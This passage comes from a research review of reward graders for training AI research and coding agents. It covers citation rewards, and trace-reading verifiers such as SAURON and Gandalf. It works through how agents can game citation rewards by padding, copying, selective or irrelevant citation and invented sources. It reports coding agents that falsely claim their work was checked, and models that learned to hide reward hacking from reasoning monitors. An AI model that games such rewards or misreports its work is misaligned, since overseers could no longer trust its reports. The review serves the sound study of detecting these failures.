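These are calculations, and Leung and colleagues did not train a model against any of the graders. They expect that training against overly strict graders would make models hedge or cite too little.

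### Is support a matter of degree?

Some apparent grader errors may be reasonable disagreements. A trial in adults gives some support to a claim about teenagers, and a ruling from another state may persuade a court without binding it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that whether a case supports a claim depends on the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the proceedings, among other things. A verdict of "supported" or "unsupported" hides these differences.

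People also disagree about whether a source supports a claim. For Verma, three legal analysts labelled ten citations from court opinions and ten from briefs. All three agreed on 90% of the citations from opinions and 80% of those from briefs. In Magesh and colleagues' study, a second labeller gave the same overall verdict on 85.4% of answers. In Leung and colleagues' benchmark, 29% of the decisions on which the labelling models disagreed included at least one half mark, although the instructions allowed only 0 or 1. If careful people differ on one citation in ten, no grader can match everyone's labels, and a policy will sometimes gain or lose reward by chance.

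This argument does not apply to the clearest failures. A page about casinos does not support a principle of securities law at all, and a quotation either appears in the source or does not. Graders also had difficulty with wrong pages, but these were not especially ambiguous for people, since Verma's analysts agreed with the intended labels at similar rates for every kind of altered citation.

Partial credit would reflect degrees of support, but it could also reward sources that are merely on the topic. Suppose that a policy finds real support for 40% of its claims, and that a page that is relevant but doesn't address the claim earns half credit. Citing such pages for the remaining claims would raise the policy's average score from 0.4 to 0.7. When a source only weakly supports a claim, it is often better to change the claim. If a trial found that a drug lowered blood pressure in 40 adults,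 the policy can report that result instead of claiming that the drug prevents strokes, and the citation then fully supports the sentence.

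## Can a grader that reads the retrieved documents reward citations safely?

A grader that reads the retrieved documents makes rewarding citations only partly safe. It can penalise invented sources, and agents trained with such graders cite more accurately. But the published designs penalise irrelevant real sources weakly or not at all, and none can detect evidence that the agent never looked for.

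The rubric's author can read documents and write facts from them into the criteria, or the grader can read the documents while scoring. DR Tulu does both. Its text-only rubric grader applies criteria based on search results, and its citation reward compares the agent's claims with snippets, the passages that the agent's search tools returned.

### Writing the facts into the criteria

Shao and colleagues call a criterion descriptive if it only names a topic, such as "discusses benchmarks", and assertive if it states the content required, such as "mentions benchmarks A and B". A text-only grader can check for that content, as it can for the dose in the bicarbonate rubric.

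Rubrics written with search results contain far more assertive criteria. A GPT-4o model with web search sorted the criteria and checked the assertive ones.

| How the rubric was written | Assertive criteria | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One general rubric for all questions | 0% | n/a |
| From the question alone ("closed-book") | 22% | 0.94 |
| From an initial search | 56% | 0.97 |
| Updated during training | 52% | 1.00 |

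The accuracy score leaves out assertions that the model could not verify, so an error about an obscure fact might not lower it.

A model writes the updated criteria after comparing eight responses to the same question, along with their search records. It can add criteria that reward newly found facts or penalise faults. The system then discards any new criterion on which all eight responses score the same. It therefore discards a criterion against a fault that all eight share, though that criterion would have given GRPO no signal to learn from anyway.

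It is less clear that search-based rubrics train better agents. In DR Tulu's tests, the agent averaged 56.7 across four benchmarks after 500 steps of training with them, compared with 55.6 with closed-book rubrics and 54.7 before this training. Most of the advantage over closed-book rubrics came from HealthBench, and across the other three it was about half a point.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse on those three benchmarks. After 75 steps, search-based rubrics averaged 63.3 and closed-book rubrics 64.8. Searching with the original question may find only part of what a good report should cover. Both comparisons measure overall report quality, not how often agents fabricate.

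DeepRubric, a method from Zhu and colleagues, splits a topic into narrower questions, retrieves passages for each one, and then writes both the research task and its criteria from those passages. The grader receives the supporting passages when it scores a factual criterion. Rubrics built this way averaged 67.1 in the same comparison.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the rubrics could detect false statements. They changed three to five facts, such as names, dates and years, in each of 750 reports. DeepRubric's criteria scored the original above the altered copy in 93.9% of pairs, compared with 86.8% for search-based criteria. But each altered report contained several errors, and detecting just one could be enough to lower its score. If a report contained four independent changes, a 93.9% success rate would mean detecting each change no more than about half the time.

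Even accurate criteria cover only part of a report. DeepRubric averages seven criteria per task, and about four of them are factual. A long report might contain 40 claims, and an invented figure that no criterion mentions would not lower the report's score.

### Scoring each claim against its source

A citation reward can cover the claims that the rubric leaves out. DR Tulu's version splits the response into claims and asks a language model two questions about each cited claim. Do the cited snippets support it fully (1), partly (0.5) or not at all (0)? And are they relevant (1) or not (0)? The claim's score is

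$$F_1=\frac{2\,s\,p}{s+p}$$

where *s* is the support score and *p* is the relevance score. If both are zero, so is *F*₁. A claim without a citation scores 1 if the model decides that it needs none, and 0 otherwise. The citation reward is

$$R_{\text{cite}}=0.6\,\overline{F_1}+0.4\,V$$

where the first term uses the average claim score, and *V* is the share of cited identifiers that match a snippet the agent retrieved. If the response cites nothing, *V* is 0.

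The following example is a calculation made for this reference. An answer has four claims, three of them with one source each.

| Claim | Support | Relevance | Claim score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully supported by its source | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Partly supported by its source | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cites a real but irrelevant source | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Needs no source and cites none | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The average claim score is 0.67. All three identifiers match retrieved snippets, so *V* is 1 and the reward is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.80. The next table shows how the reward changes if the agent handles the third claim differently.

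| What the agent does with the third claim | Citation reward |
|---|---|
| Finds a source that fully supports it | 0.95 |
| Removes the claim | 0.93 |
| Cites a real but irrelevant source | 0.80 |
| Leaves it without a source | 0.80 |
| Invents a source identifier | 0.67 |

Inventing an identifier lowers the reward by 0.13 compared with leaving the claim uncited, so the reward discourages fabricated citations. Misattributing the claim to an irrelevant source earns the same reward as leaving it uncited. The agent would earn more by removing the claim, but the claim may also satisfy a rubric criterion, and removing it would then lose that credit. Citing an irrelevant source could even earn more on average than citing nothing, since graders sometimes accept sources that do not support the claim.

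The identifier check also applies only to formal citations. If the agent names an invented trial without citing an identifier, the claim scores 0 but *V* stays at 1, for a total of 0.80. The text-only rubric grader might still give credit for naming a trial.

Padding can also raise the score. Adding six linking sentences that need no source would raise the average claim score from 0.67 to 0.87 and the reward from 0.80 to 0.92, even though the irrelevant citation would still be there.

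Safety also depends heavily on the grader's instructions for judging support. In the prompt that Zhu and colleagues use for their similar reward, "fully supported" requires only that most of the statement's information come from the snippet. "Partially supported" allows a small part of the statement to contradict the snippet. A sentence with the right drug, trial and outcome but the wrong percentage could therefore earn two-thirds or even all of the credit.

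### What happened when DR Tulu's citation reward was switched off?

Removing the citation reward left DR Tulu's overall performance about the same, but this does not show that the reward was unnecessary for accurate citations. Shao and colleagues trained two copies of the model from step 650 to step 1,300, one with the reward and one without. The copy trained with the reward averaged 60.6 across four benchmarks, and the other averaged 61.2.

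Both copies had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps, so they may have learned to cite well. The averages also combine citation quality with many other qualities. Citations affect half the score on one benchmark, SQAv2, where the two copies scored 86.4 and 86.7, but the comparison does not give their citation scores separately.

The later part of the main training run suggests that the habit can fade. Shao and colleagues turned off the citation reward after step 650 because it was slowing training and no longer improving performance. They turned it back on from step 3,350 to step 4,000 because citation performance had dropped. The table combines their SQAv2 results with Zhu and colleagues' tests of two intermediate versions. Precision measures how well the cited sources match their claims, and recall measures how many of the claims that need support have it.

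| Training steps | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.3 | 51.6 |
| 1,000 | 90.6 | 76.1 |
| 1,900 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| 4,000 | 90.5 | 71.6 |

Both measures rose sharply at first. Precision then dipped and recovered, while recall kept falling. The later changes are small and come from two teams' tests, so they could partly reflect differences in search results or grading. Separate citation scores for the two copies trained from step 650 would be better evidence.

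Training also included a weaker reward for format, which gave 0.3 out of 1 for including at least one citation, whether or not its identifier was valid. This could encourage fabrication when a search fails. If an agent retrieves nothing but still writes claims that need sources, its citation reward is 0 whether or not it invents identifiers, but inventing one earns the format reward. DR Tulu's search service failed several times during training because the account ran out of credit. Giving the format reward for citations only when an identifier matches a retrieved snippet would remove this incentive.

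### Requiring a chain of evidence

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, train agents on questions with a known short answer that takes several steps to find. Their Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR) check the evidence for each step. An invented example is "Which river runs through the birthplace of the engineer who designed the first bridge in a certain city?" The bridge, engineer, birthplace and river are hidden entities, which the agent has to identify. Before training, a model turns the question into four facts:

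- The bridge was the first in the city.
- The engineer designed the bridge.
- The engineer was born in the town.
- The river runs through the town.

The grader then takes three steps:

1. It checks whether the final response names every hidden entity in each fact.
2. It gathers what the agent retrieved from the pages it cites, and checks whether this material supports each fact.
3. It starts from the answer and counts only the supported facts that connect to it through other supported facts.

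Suppose the agent names all four entities but cites no evidence for the engineer's birthplace. Three of the four facts have support, but only the last connects to the river. The two facts about the bridge don't, because the link between the engineer and the town is missing. The rubric score is therefore 1/4, not 3/4.

This score makes up 30% of the reward, and the other 70% is for the correct answer. A wrong answer earns nothing, however good its citations are. For a correct answer, the reward is

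$$R=0.7+0.3\,\frac{C}{C_{\max}}$$

where *C* is the share of facts that pass all three steps and *C*max is the highest share in the group of responses. A correct guess with no evidence therefore still earns 0.7, while admitting that the search failed earns nothing.

CaRR improved accuracy at both model sizes. The table shows averages across four search benchmarks, with agents allowed twice as much context as in training.

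| Training | 4-billion-parameter model | 30-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.3 | 37.6 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 28.7 | 37.0 |
| Reward for correct answers plus CaRR | 36.6 | 43.0 |

Zhang, Lv and colleagues also compared how three versions of the larger model cited evidence on questions that all three could solve. These questions involved an average of 10.1 facts each. Before reinforcement learning, the cited pages supported an average of 6.2 of those facts. This fell to 5.3 after training that rewarded only correct answers, and rose to 6.6 after training with CaRR.

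These figures suggest that rewarding only the answer can weaken the evidence behind it, and that a grader with access to the pages can reverse the effect. But the measure closely resembles the reward used in training, so it probably favours CaRR. It also counts missing support, not invented sources.

Both the evidence-chain check and the requirement for a correct answer mattered. Without the chain check, the smaller model's average fell from 36.6 to 31.9, because it learned to find entities that fit individual facts but were unrelated to the answer. When wrong answers could also earn the citation reward, the average fell to 27.1, below the model's starting average. Zhang, Lv and colleagues explain that in groups with few correct answers, this change reinforced some of the wrong answers.

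That result makes CaRR hard to apply to research reports. A report on the causes of a housing shortage has no single answer that a program can check, so there may be no way to tell when its citations deserve credit. CaRR also needs a question that a model can split into linked facts in advance. The larger model's score on a report-writing benchmark did rise from 39.3 with answer-only training to 42.0 with CaRR, but none of the four qualities scored in that benchmark is citation accuracy.

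CaRR can also miss misattributions, because its grader compares each fact with all the cited pages together. A response can attach a fact to the wrong page and still pass if another cited page supports it. Checking each claim against its own source, as DR Tulu does, would catch this.

### How agents can exploit a citation reward

An agent can raise its citation score by copying sentences word for word from snippets, because a copied sentence has almost perfect support. *DEEPRUBRIC*'s prompt describes full support as a close match between statement and snippet. Shao and colleagues give copying as an example of a fault that DR Tulu's updated criteria can penalise. Copied sentences may be accurate, but a report made of them can fail to answer the question or reconcile sources that disagree.

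An agent can also exploit the grader by citing as many pages as possible. When a grader reads all the cited pages together, an extra page can only add support. CaRR therefore considers no more than 20 links per response. This limit is loose, since the larger model cited an average of 4.3 pages after training, less than a quarter of the maximum.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (July 2026) trains a search agent with a penalty for unnecessary citations. Its training method, abstention-aware reinforcement learning (AWA-RL), gives the grader a list of the facts needed to support the answer to each question. A coverage score measures how many of those facts the citations contain. A redundancy score rises from 0 to 1 as the share of repetitive or irrelevant citations grows, and reaches 1 when that share exceeds half.

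AWA-RL converts each score to standard deviations above or below the group's average. It then weights coverage by 3, the result (correct answer, wrong answer or abstention) by 2, and redundancy by −1.

These weights may not stop an agent from citing everything. Suppose four responses have the same result. Two cite only the passages they need and cover 75% of the required facts. The other two cite every passage they retrieved and cover all the facts, but most of their citations are irrelevant. The careful responses are one standard deviation below average on both coverage and redundancy, so they score −3 + 1 = −2, while the others score 3 − 1 = +2. The redundancy penalty would decide the outcome only if coverage were equal, in which case the careful responses would score +1 and the others −1.

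DeepRubric's citation reward resembles DR Tulu's, but part of it rises with the number of distinct valid sources, up to six, and another part with how evenly they are spread through the text. In the four-claim example, with well-spaced citations, the reward would be 0.747 if the third claim had no citation, 0.760 if it cited an irrelevant page, and 0.631 if it cited an invented identifier. An irrelevant citation therefore earns a slightly higher reward than no citation, even if the grader correctly finds that it supports nothing.

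The table compares the four designs.

| System | What the grader compares | Role in the reward | Limit on excess citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | Each claim with its own snippets | Separate reward, active for 1,300 of 4,000 steps | Lower score for irrelevant sources on claims that need none |
| CaRR | Facts from the question with all cited pages | 30%, paid only for correct answers | 20 links |
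| DeepRubric | Each claim with its own snippets | 20%, alongside 50% for the rubric, 20% for format and 10% for searching | As in DR Tulu, but with credit for up to six sources |
| AWA-RL | Known supporting facts with cited passages | Coverage weighted 3, against 2 for the result | Redundancy penalty weighted 1 |

DeepRubric's citation incentives are small in absolute terms because the citation score has a 20% weight. Citing an irrelevant page scores 0.013 higher than citing nothing, which adds less than 0.003 to the total reward. Even after GRPO's scaling, differences in the rubric score will usually matter more.

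In practice, DeepRubric's agent cited more accurately as reinforcement learning went on, with its citation precision on SQAv2 rising from 83.9 to 91.5 and its citation recall from 61.4 to 72.2. In a blind comparison of 30 pairs of reports, human reviewers preferred its citations in 11 pairs and DR Tulu's in seven, with 12 ties. An incentive for irrelevant citations therefore does not necessarily make them common, at least in a run of 140 steps.

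### Paying an agent to admit that it found nothing

An agent that finds no evidence needs an alternative to citing something irrelevant. In AWA-RL, Zhang, Fan and colleagues reward the agent for abstaining. A fixed reward led their untrained search agent to refuse almost every question, so they vary the reward with the question's difficulty.

They first estimate the probability *p* that a model trained without abstention credit answers a question correctly. The basic credit for abstaining is then

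$$A=1-\max(p,0.05)^{\gamma}$$

where γ is a setting that they call the "courage" factor. A lower value reduces the credit and encourages the agent to attempt more questions. At their preferred setting of 0.2, the credits for three example questions are as follows.

| Chance of answering correctly | Credit for abstaining | Better choice on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.45 | Abstain |
| 20% | 0.28 | Abstain |
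| 80% | 0.04 | Answer |

A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so answering and abstaining break even when the chance of being correct is about 25%. The system also reduces the credit for abstaining if the agent abstains more often than expected across a batch of questions, and increases it if the agent abstains too rarely.

The method worked best for a model that had first learned to search by imitating a stronger one. Without abstention credit, this model answered 55.2% of questions correctly and 43.6% wrongly. With AWA-RL, correct answers fell to 52.9% and wrong answers to 27.9%. A fixed credit of 0.2 reduced wrong answers to 27.3% but lowered correct answers further, to 48.8%.

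In a research report, the equivalent would be giving the agent credit for writing "I found no reliable estimate" about a figure. Developers would need to estimate how often the agent could find such a figure, which is harder than estimating how often it answers a short question correctly. The AWA-RL tests used questions with known answers and a fixed copy of Wikipedia, so they do not show whether the method would work for reports.

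### What the retrieved documents cannot show

If a retrieved page gives a false survival rate and the agent repeats it accurately, the citation earns full credit because the page fully supports the claim. Zhang, Fan and colleagues acknowledge that misinformation in the search environment can shape what an agent learns to treat as true. A grader could favour more reliable sources or require two independent ones, but it would then have to judge reliability as well as whether the sources support the claim.

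Old documents cause a related problem. DeepRubric draws its general knowledge from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so a criterion based on that copy could penalise an agent for giving a newer, correct figure. The agent will rarely find a newer figure during training, because it searches the same material, but it could find one on the live web. Zhu and colleagues say their training tasks may not represent subjects where information changes quickly.

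Sometimes the grader can see only a source's title. Shao and colleagues tested DR Tulu on 47 expert-written questions about disease-causing gene variants, and used another model to check whether sources supported the claims. When only a title was available, they instructed that model to count the source as support if the title suggested the paper was likely to be relevant. Using the same rule in training would reward citing sources that are merely on topic.

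Selective citation is harder to detect. Suppose an agent retrieves five trials of a drug, of which two found a benefit and three found none, and cites only the two that found a benefit. Every sentence about those two trials can be accurate and fully supported. DR Tulu's citation reward would give the answer full marks, because the reward compares each claim only with the snippets it cites. Shao and colleagues list selective citation among the possible harms of such agents.

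A grader that also read the uncited snippets could notice the other three trials. But if the agent had searched only for "benefits of the drug", it might never have retrieved them. Rewards for searching do not solve this, because they depend on the number of searches and not on whether the queries were balanced. DR Tulu's search reward reaches its maximum at three searches and DeepRubric's at six. Reading the agent's queries could reveal a one-sided search, just as reading its tool record can reveal a test that never ran.

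The grader could instead run its own search for contrary evidence, but it might not find the same pages as the agent. When Shao and colleagues sent 100 queries to Google twice within a short interval, the two lists of ten results shared an average of 7.7 results. After a week, the overlap was 6.0. A grader therefore needs the saved snippets to judge whether the agent reported its sources accurately, and a fresh search to judge whether it missed something important. If the fresh search finds a contradictory trial, the grader also needs the agent's search record to determine whether the agent ignored that trial or had no chance to see it.

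## Can a grader that reads the agent's tool record catch false reports of work?

A grader that reads the tool trace can catch most reports of work that never happened, because the trace contradicts them. In the strongest test so far, one such grader caught 97% of planted faults and wrongly flagged 2% of clean runs. Researchers have trained agents with rewards based on traces or final states, but they measured task success, not whether the agents' reports became more honest. A trace also cannot show whether a check was good enough, or whether the reasoning an agent describes took place.

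### What each source of evidence can settle

Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, describe a user who asks an agent to track February spending and update a report on savings for a house. The agent replies, "Done—report updated." The record behind that reply contains 51 events, including 19 tool calls. The table shows what a grader can learn from each source.

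| Source | What it can settle | Example | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's message | What the agent told the user | Says that the report is updated | Yes |
| Final state | What exists when the agent stops | The stored savings goal is $20,000 | Yes |
| Tool trace | What the agent did, and in what order | Looked up the Chase bank account before reporting the total | Yes |
| Final state and trace together | Whether the saved work matches what the agent found | The saved Amazon total matches the account data | No: $1,147 saved, $1,832.48 retrieved |

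The grader can find the error in the last row only by comparing the saved report with the trace. The report contains a plausible total, and the trace contains a successful lookup. The comparison doesn't show why the numbers differ. The agent may have left out some purchases, added them up wrongly or invented the total.

Reading the trace can remove the reward for a false report, but it does not automatically make an honest report score higher. The earlier rubric for a function that averages a list of numbers gives 5 points for the function, 3 for a test with an empty list and 2 if the test passed. The table compares a text-only grader with one that awards the 5 test points only for what the trace confirms.

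| What the agent did | What it reported | Text only | With the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the test, which passed | The test passed | 10 | 10 |
| Ran no test | The test passed | 10 | 5 |
| Ran no test | It did not test the function | 5 | 5 |
| Ran the test, which failed | The test passed | 10 | 8 |
| Ran the test, which failed | The test failed | 8 | 8 |

Each false report now gets the same score as an honest report of the same work. For honest reports to score higher, the rubric would also need to penalize false reports or give credit for accurate ones.

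### Grading from inside the environment

Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, describe Gandalf, a grader that is itself an agent. After the graded agent stops, Gandalf works in a temporary copy of that agent's workspace, with a terminal, a file editor and the environment's own tools. It can open a spreadsheet, read the formulas and repeat a calculation, but its permissions prevent it from changing the original work. For each criterion, it chooses which files to open and what to check.

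To test it, they built BankerVerifierBench from 24 investment-banking tasks, such as valuing a company. Two bankers independently judged each of the 2,464 criteria, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. A second, unpublished test used 396 criteria from personal tasks such as managing a calendar. The table compares four graders, all using Gemini 3 Flash.

| Grader | What it reads | Wrong verdicts, banking | Wrong verdicts, personal tasks | Cost of grading the banking tasks |
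|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | Files in their original formats | 9.2% | 5.3% | $9.81 |
| Archipelago | Text extracted from changed files | 10.3% | 21.8% | $46.73 |
| AutoRubric | The trace, but no files | 11.1% | 7.6% | $80.92 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, in a fixed sequence of steps | 18.5% | 19.8% | $53.25 |

The two bankers disagreed on 7.9% of criteria, so Gandalf's error rate was not far above the rate at which experts disagreed. Gandalf's small lead over Archipelago on the banking tasks could be due to chance, but it cost about a fifth as much.

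Gandalf could also read the full trace in the banking tests, so those results do not show how well a grader does without it. They also do not show which of Gandalf's features matter. Removing the written guidance on banking conventions, or the environment's special tools, made no clear difference to accuracy. Dücker and colleagues suggest that the tools added little because the graded agent had already copied much of the data into its workspace, and because many criteria stated the expected value. RewardKit, a similar grader that another team developed at the same time, was about as accurate and cost 24% to 44% less.

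Graders with similar overall accuracy can make different kinds of error. With Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf accepted about 14% of the unmet criteria and rejected about 7% of the met ones. With GPT-6.1-Sol, it accepted about 3% of the unmet criteria but rejected 16% of the met ones. Dücker and colleagues point out that rejecting good work can slow training, while accepting bad work can reinforce it.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) provides some evidence for the second risk. The researchers used deliberately flawed graders to train a model with 4 billion parameters to explain decisions made by rules written in code, while an exact grader tracked the true score. In every repeat, the model trained with one lenient grader ended with a lower true score than a model trained on the exact reward. A second lenient grader did even more damage. The task was narrow, but the result suggests that GPT-6.1-Sol's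 errors would be the safer kind for training.

### Checking the grader's own claims

A grader with access to all the evidence can still look in the wrong place or misreport what it found. SAURON, the system that Sanayei and colleagues built, therefore separates finding evidence from accepting it:

1. A small model groups criteria that are likely to need the same evidence and writes a short guide to the run.
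2. An investigating model searches the trace and the final state. Each query returns a limited amount of material.
3. The investigator proposes factual claims, each with the location of its source.
4. A separate step retrieves that source and checks the claim. A program can compare exact values. For claims that need interpretation, another model sees only the claim and the cited passage.
5. The investigator proposes a verdict, which the system accepts only if verified claims support it.

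In the savings example, if the investigator claims that the agent emailed the report but the location the investigator cites contains no such event, the system rejects the claim. Any criterion still undecided when the investigation's budget runs out counts as unmet.

Sanayei and colleagues compared SAURON with human judgments on 2,586 criteria from 100 personal-assistant runs. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SAURON had an F1 score of 0.96 for identifying unmet criteria, compared with 0.92 for Gandalf, and cost 23% less. On the 411 criteria about how the agent worked, SAURON scored 0.97 and Gandalf 0.90. In this comparison, Gandalf did not have the trace, and AutoRubric read only the agent's final response. AutoRubric scored 0.77 on those 411 criteria and 0.65 overall.

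### A test with planted faults

The same researchers also edited recorded runs to create 637 pairs, each with a faulty copy and a clean one, covering 13 kinds of fault with 49 pairs each. For one kind, they deleted a successful tool call. For another, they changed a saved value so that it no longer matched what the agent had reported. A grader detects a fault if it gives the right verdict on the faulty copy, and raises a false alarm if it gives the wrong verdict on the clean one.

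| Grader | Faults detected | False alarms | Cost per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAURON | 97% | 2% | $0.21 |
| AutoRubric, response only | 51% | 68% | $0.02 |
| AutoRubric with the full trace | 84% | 13% | $0.26 |
| Gandalf without the trace | 52% | 43% | $0.67 |
| Gandalf with the full trace | 74% | 7% | $0.99 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 78% | 42% | $0.07 |
| Archipelago | 58% | 50% | $0.24 |

The response-only grader flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones. For most kinds of fault, the clean and faulty copies have the same final message, so this grader could not tell them apart. It can then score below chance, because an abstention counts as an error on either copy. A grader that always answered "cannot tell" would detect 0% of faults and have a false-alarm rate of 100%.

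Giving the older graders the full trace helped, but a large gap remained between them and SAURON. The gap was widest on faults where the saved state conflicted with the agent's account. On these faults, SAURON scored 0.90, measured as detection rate minus false-alarm rate. Gandalf, which had both the trace and the saved state, scored −0.27. AutoRubric scored −0.94, but it did not have the saved state, so many of its errors may have been abstentions.

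The fault closest to a false verification claim is a sentence added to the final message about an action the agent never took. The clean copy instead gets a sentence about an action that the trace confirms. SAURON scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on this and every other kind of fault except a tool call moved to after the final reply. On that kind, it scored 0.69, while AutoRubric with the trace scored 1.00.

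If these detection rates held during training, a small penalty would be enough to make honesty score higher than fabrication on average. By the earlier break-even calculation, for an agent that fabricates only because it has nothing real to report, the penalty must exceed (1 − *d*)/*d* of the criterion's weight, where *d* is the detection rate. That threshold is about 3% of the weight at SAURON's detection rate and 35% at the rate for Gandalf with the trace.

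### Where does the advantage come from?

Sanayei and colleagues removed parts of SAURON in turn and tested each version on 860 verdicts. The full system's F1 score was 0.96.

| Change | Effect on F1 | Cost relative to full system |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the trace | −0.15 | 1.00 |
| Whole trace supplied at once, not searched | +0.01 | 3.03 |
| No checking of claims against their sources | −0.03 | 0.60 |
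| No short guide to the run | 0.00 | 1.15 |
| Separate investigation for each criterion | −0.01 | 1.63 |

Access to the trace mattered most. Checking each claim added only 0.03 and accounted for 40% of the cost, so it probably does not explain most of SAURON's lead over older graders that also had the trace. SAURON's instructions may explain more of it. They require the investigator to look for conflicts between trace and state and never to accept work based only on the agent's claims, while the older graders kept their standard instructions.

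Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found that guidance also helped on real reports, 37% of which contained at least one false or unsupported claim. They gave GPT-6 Astra each report and the trace that led up to it. When they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them, and 21% of its alarms were false. Their FaithDetector used the same model but guided it with the kinds of false report they had found in earlier cases. It caught 87%, and 9% of its alarms were false.

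Both teams tested a detector they had designed themselves. SAURON's researchers also wrote the faults, which resemble the evidence the system is built to find. SAURON has special categories for missing tool calls, event order and conflicts between trace and state, and the faults include deleted calls, reordered calls and altered state. The researchers finalized the system's design before the test and used separate runs to develop it, but all the runs came from one agent, Claude Opus 4.8, doing one type of work.

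SAURON did less well on TRAIL, a collection of 148 agent traces in which other researchers had labelled real errors. It had to name the type and location of each error. In general assistant tasks it got both right for 44% of the errors, compared with 25% for Gandalf. In software tasks the figures were 10% and 6%. These results suggest that planted faults are easier to find than natural ones, but they do not contradict the 97%, because TRAIL covers many errors besides false reports and includes no final state.

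### Has anyone trained an agent this way?

No published experiment has yet used Gandalf or SAURON as a training reward. Both teams leave that to future work, and Sanayei and colleagues add that their test does not show whether SAURON could withstand a policy trained to exploit it.

Cost is one obstacle. Grading one personal-assistant run with SAURON and GPT-5.6 Sol costs about $3. At 80 rollouts per task, as in Rezaei and colleagues' training runs, that would be about $238 a task. Using GPT-5.6 Luna instead would cut the cost per task to about $6, with an F1 score of 0.91. *Agent-R²* (2026) describes an office-work agent whose developers rejected an agent grader as too inefficient for training and instead used a model that read converted copies of the files.

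Training software can be another obstacle. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the reward function in veRL, a common training framework, often receives only the answer text and a reference answer. A developer who wants to check tool calls then has to extract them from the rollout text.

The closest training results come from graders that inspect either the final state or the trace. In *VeriCUA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a grader for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The grader uses one model to decide what to check and when to stop, and another to operate the computer and find the evidence. For example, if every slide in a presentation needs notes, one slide without them is enough to fail the task.

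On three benchmarks, this grader agreed with a program's verdict 74% of the time on average, compared with 69% for GPT-5.4 with the same tools and some worked examples. Using it as the reward raised an agent's task success by 3.21 percentage points overall and by 5.40 points on tasks that involved several applications, which were not part of the agent's training. But the reward depended only on whether the task succeeded, so an agent that did the work correctly and falsely claimed to have checked it would have received the same reward as one that made no such claim.

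Rewards can also be based on the trace. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) divided each run into stages, such as finding a fault and testing a repair, and rewarded the agent for reaching each stage's goal. They warn that an agent could satisfy a requirement for repeated repair attempts by running the same test command several times. Their system therefore penalises repeated and empty commands but never rewards individual commands. The trained models outperformed their starting models by an average of 9.89% across three software benchmarks, but the researchers do not report how often the models made false claims.

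*Orchard* (2026) describes a more direct reward for checking. A model reads the whole trace and scores how carefully the agent verified its work, including whether it wrote tests that reproduced the problem and took failures seriously. This could make agents test more and so leave them fewer results to invent, but it does not directly penalise a false statement in the final message.

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes agents trained with a rubric grader in a simulated business. The researchers read a sample of runs from before and after training, looking for responses in which the agent claimed to meet criteria without doing the work. They found no general decline in quality, but this method could miss an invented check in an otherwise good response.

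A grader that reads the trace may not remove every cause of false reports. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests two ways training could produce them. First, the grader may be unable to distinguish finished work from a claim that it is finished. Access to the trace should help with this. Second, the training tasks may be so easy that the agent always does the work it reports. The reward then never distinguishes doing the work from only claiming to have done it, and the agent might start making false claims only when it meets harder work in real use. To prevent this, training would need tasks on which agents are sometimes tempted to skip a check.

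### When a real check proves too little

A trace can confirm that a check ran without showing that it was adequate. In one case Yang and colleagues describe, a coding agent had tried to fix a plugin that froze at startup. The agent tested it with a stand-in for the real program, and the test passed in 19 milliseconds. It then assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but the plugin hung again when the user tried it.

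In another case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done." All the tests were real, but the agent had sent the changes to the wrong repository. A grader that looked only for passing tests would have accepted both reports.

A criterion such as "tested the function with an empty list" is clearer than "tested the edge cases", but the rubric's author has to anticipate which cases could fail. The grader could also run more tests itself, but these would check whether the work is correct, not whether the agent had grounds for its report.

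The trace can also leave out the evidence that matters. One agent ran a code checker but filtered its output to show only the summary line, which gave the number of files checked, 236. The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. The trace accurately recorded what the agent saw, but the agent's own command had limited that to the summary line. Yang and colleagues could not classify 56 of 395 disputed claims, about 14%, because the records did not establish the state of the work.

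The record must also be reliable. Ding and colleagues warn that an agent can earn credit for work it did not do if the reward is based on a logged summary that differs from what ran. The software that runs the tools, not the agent, should therefore write the log. Even then, the trace contains text the agent wrote, and Sanayei and colleagues acknowledge that such text could mislead a model that reads it.

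### Can a model report on its own reasoning?

A trace can show that an agent opened two guidelines, but not that it compared them, so it can't confirm a claim like "I weighed both guidelines and chose the one that fits this patient better." Reading the reasoning the agent wrote before answering may help, if the developer has access to it. But rewarding the agent for the content of this reasoning could teach it to write the expected steps. Sanayei and colleagues cite research in which models trained against a monitor of their reasoning learned to hide evidence of reward hacking.

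Another approach is to ask the model afterwards whether it followed its instructions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate report after its answer. This "confession" lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. That score does not affect the reward for the answer, so admitting a shortcut carries no penalty. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the model trained on its confession instead of the task 25% of the time.

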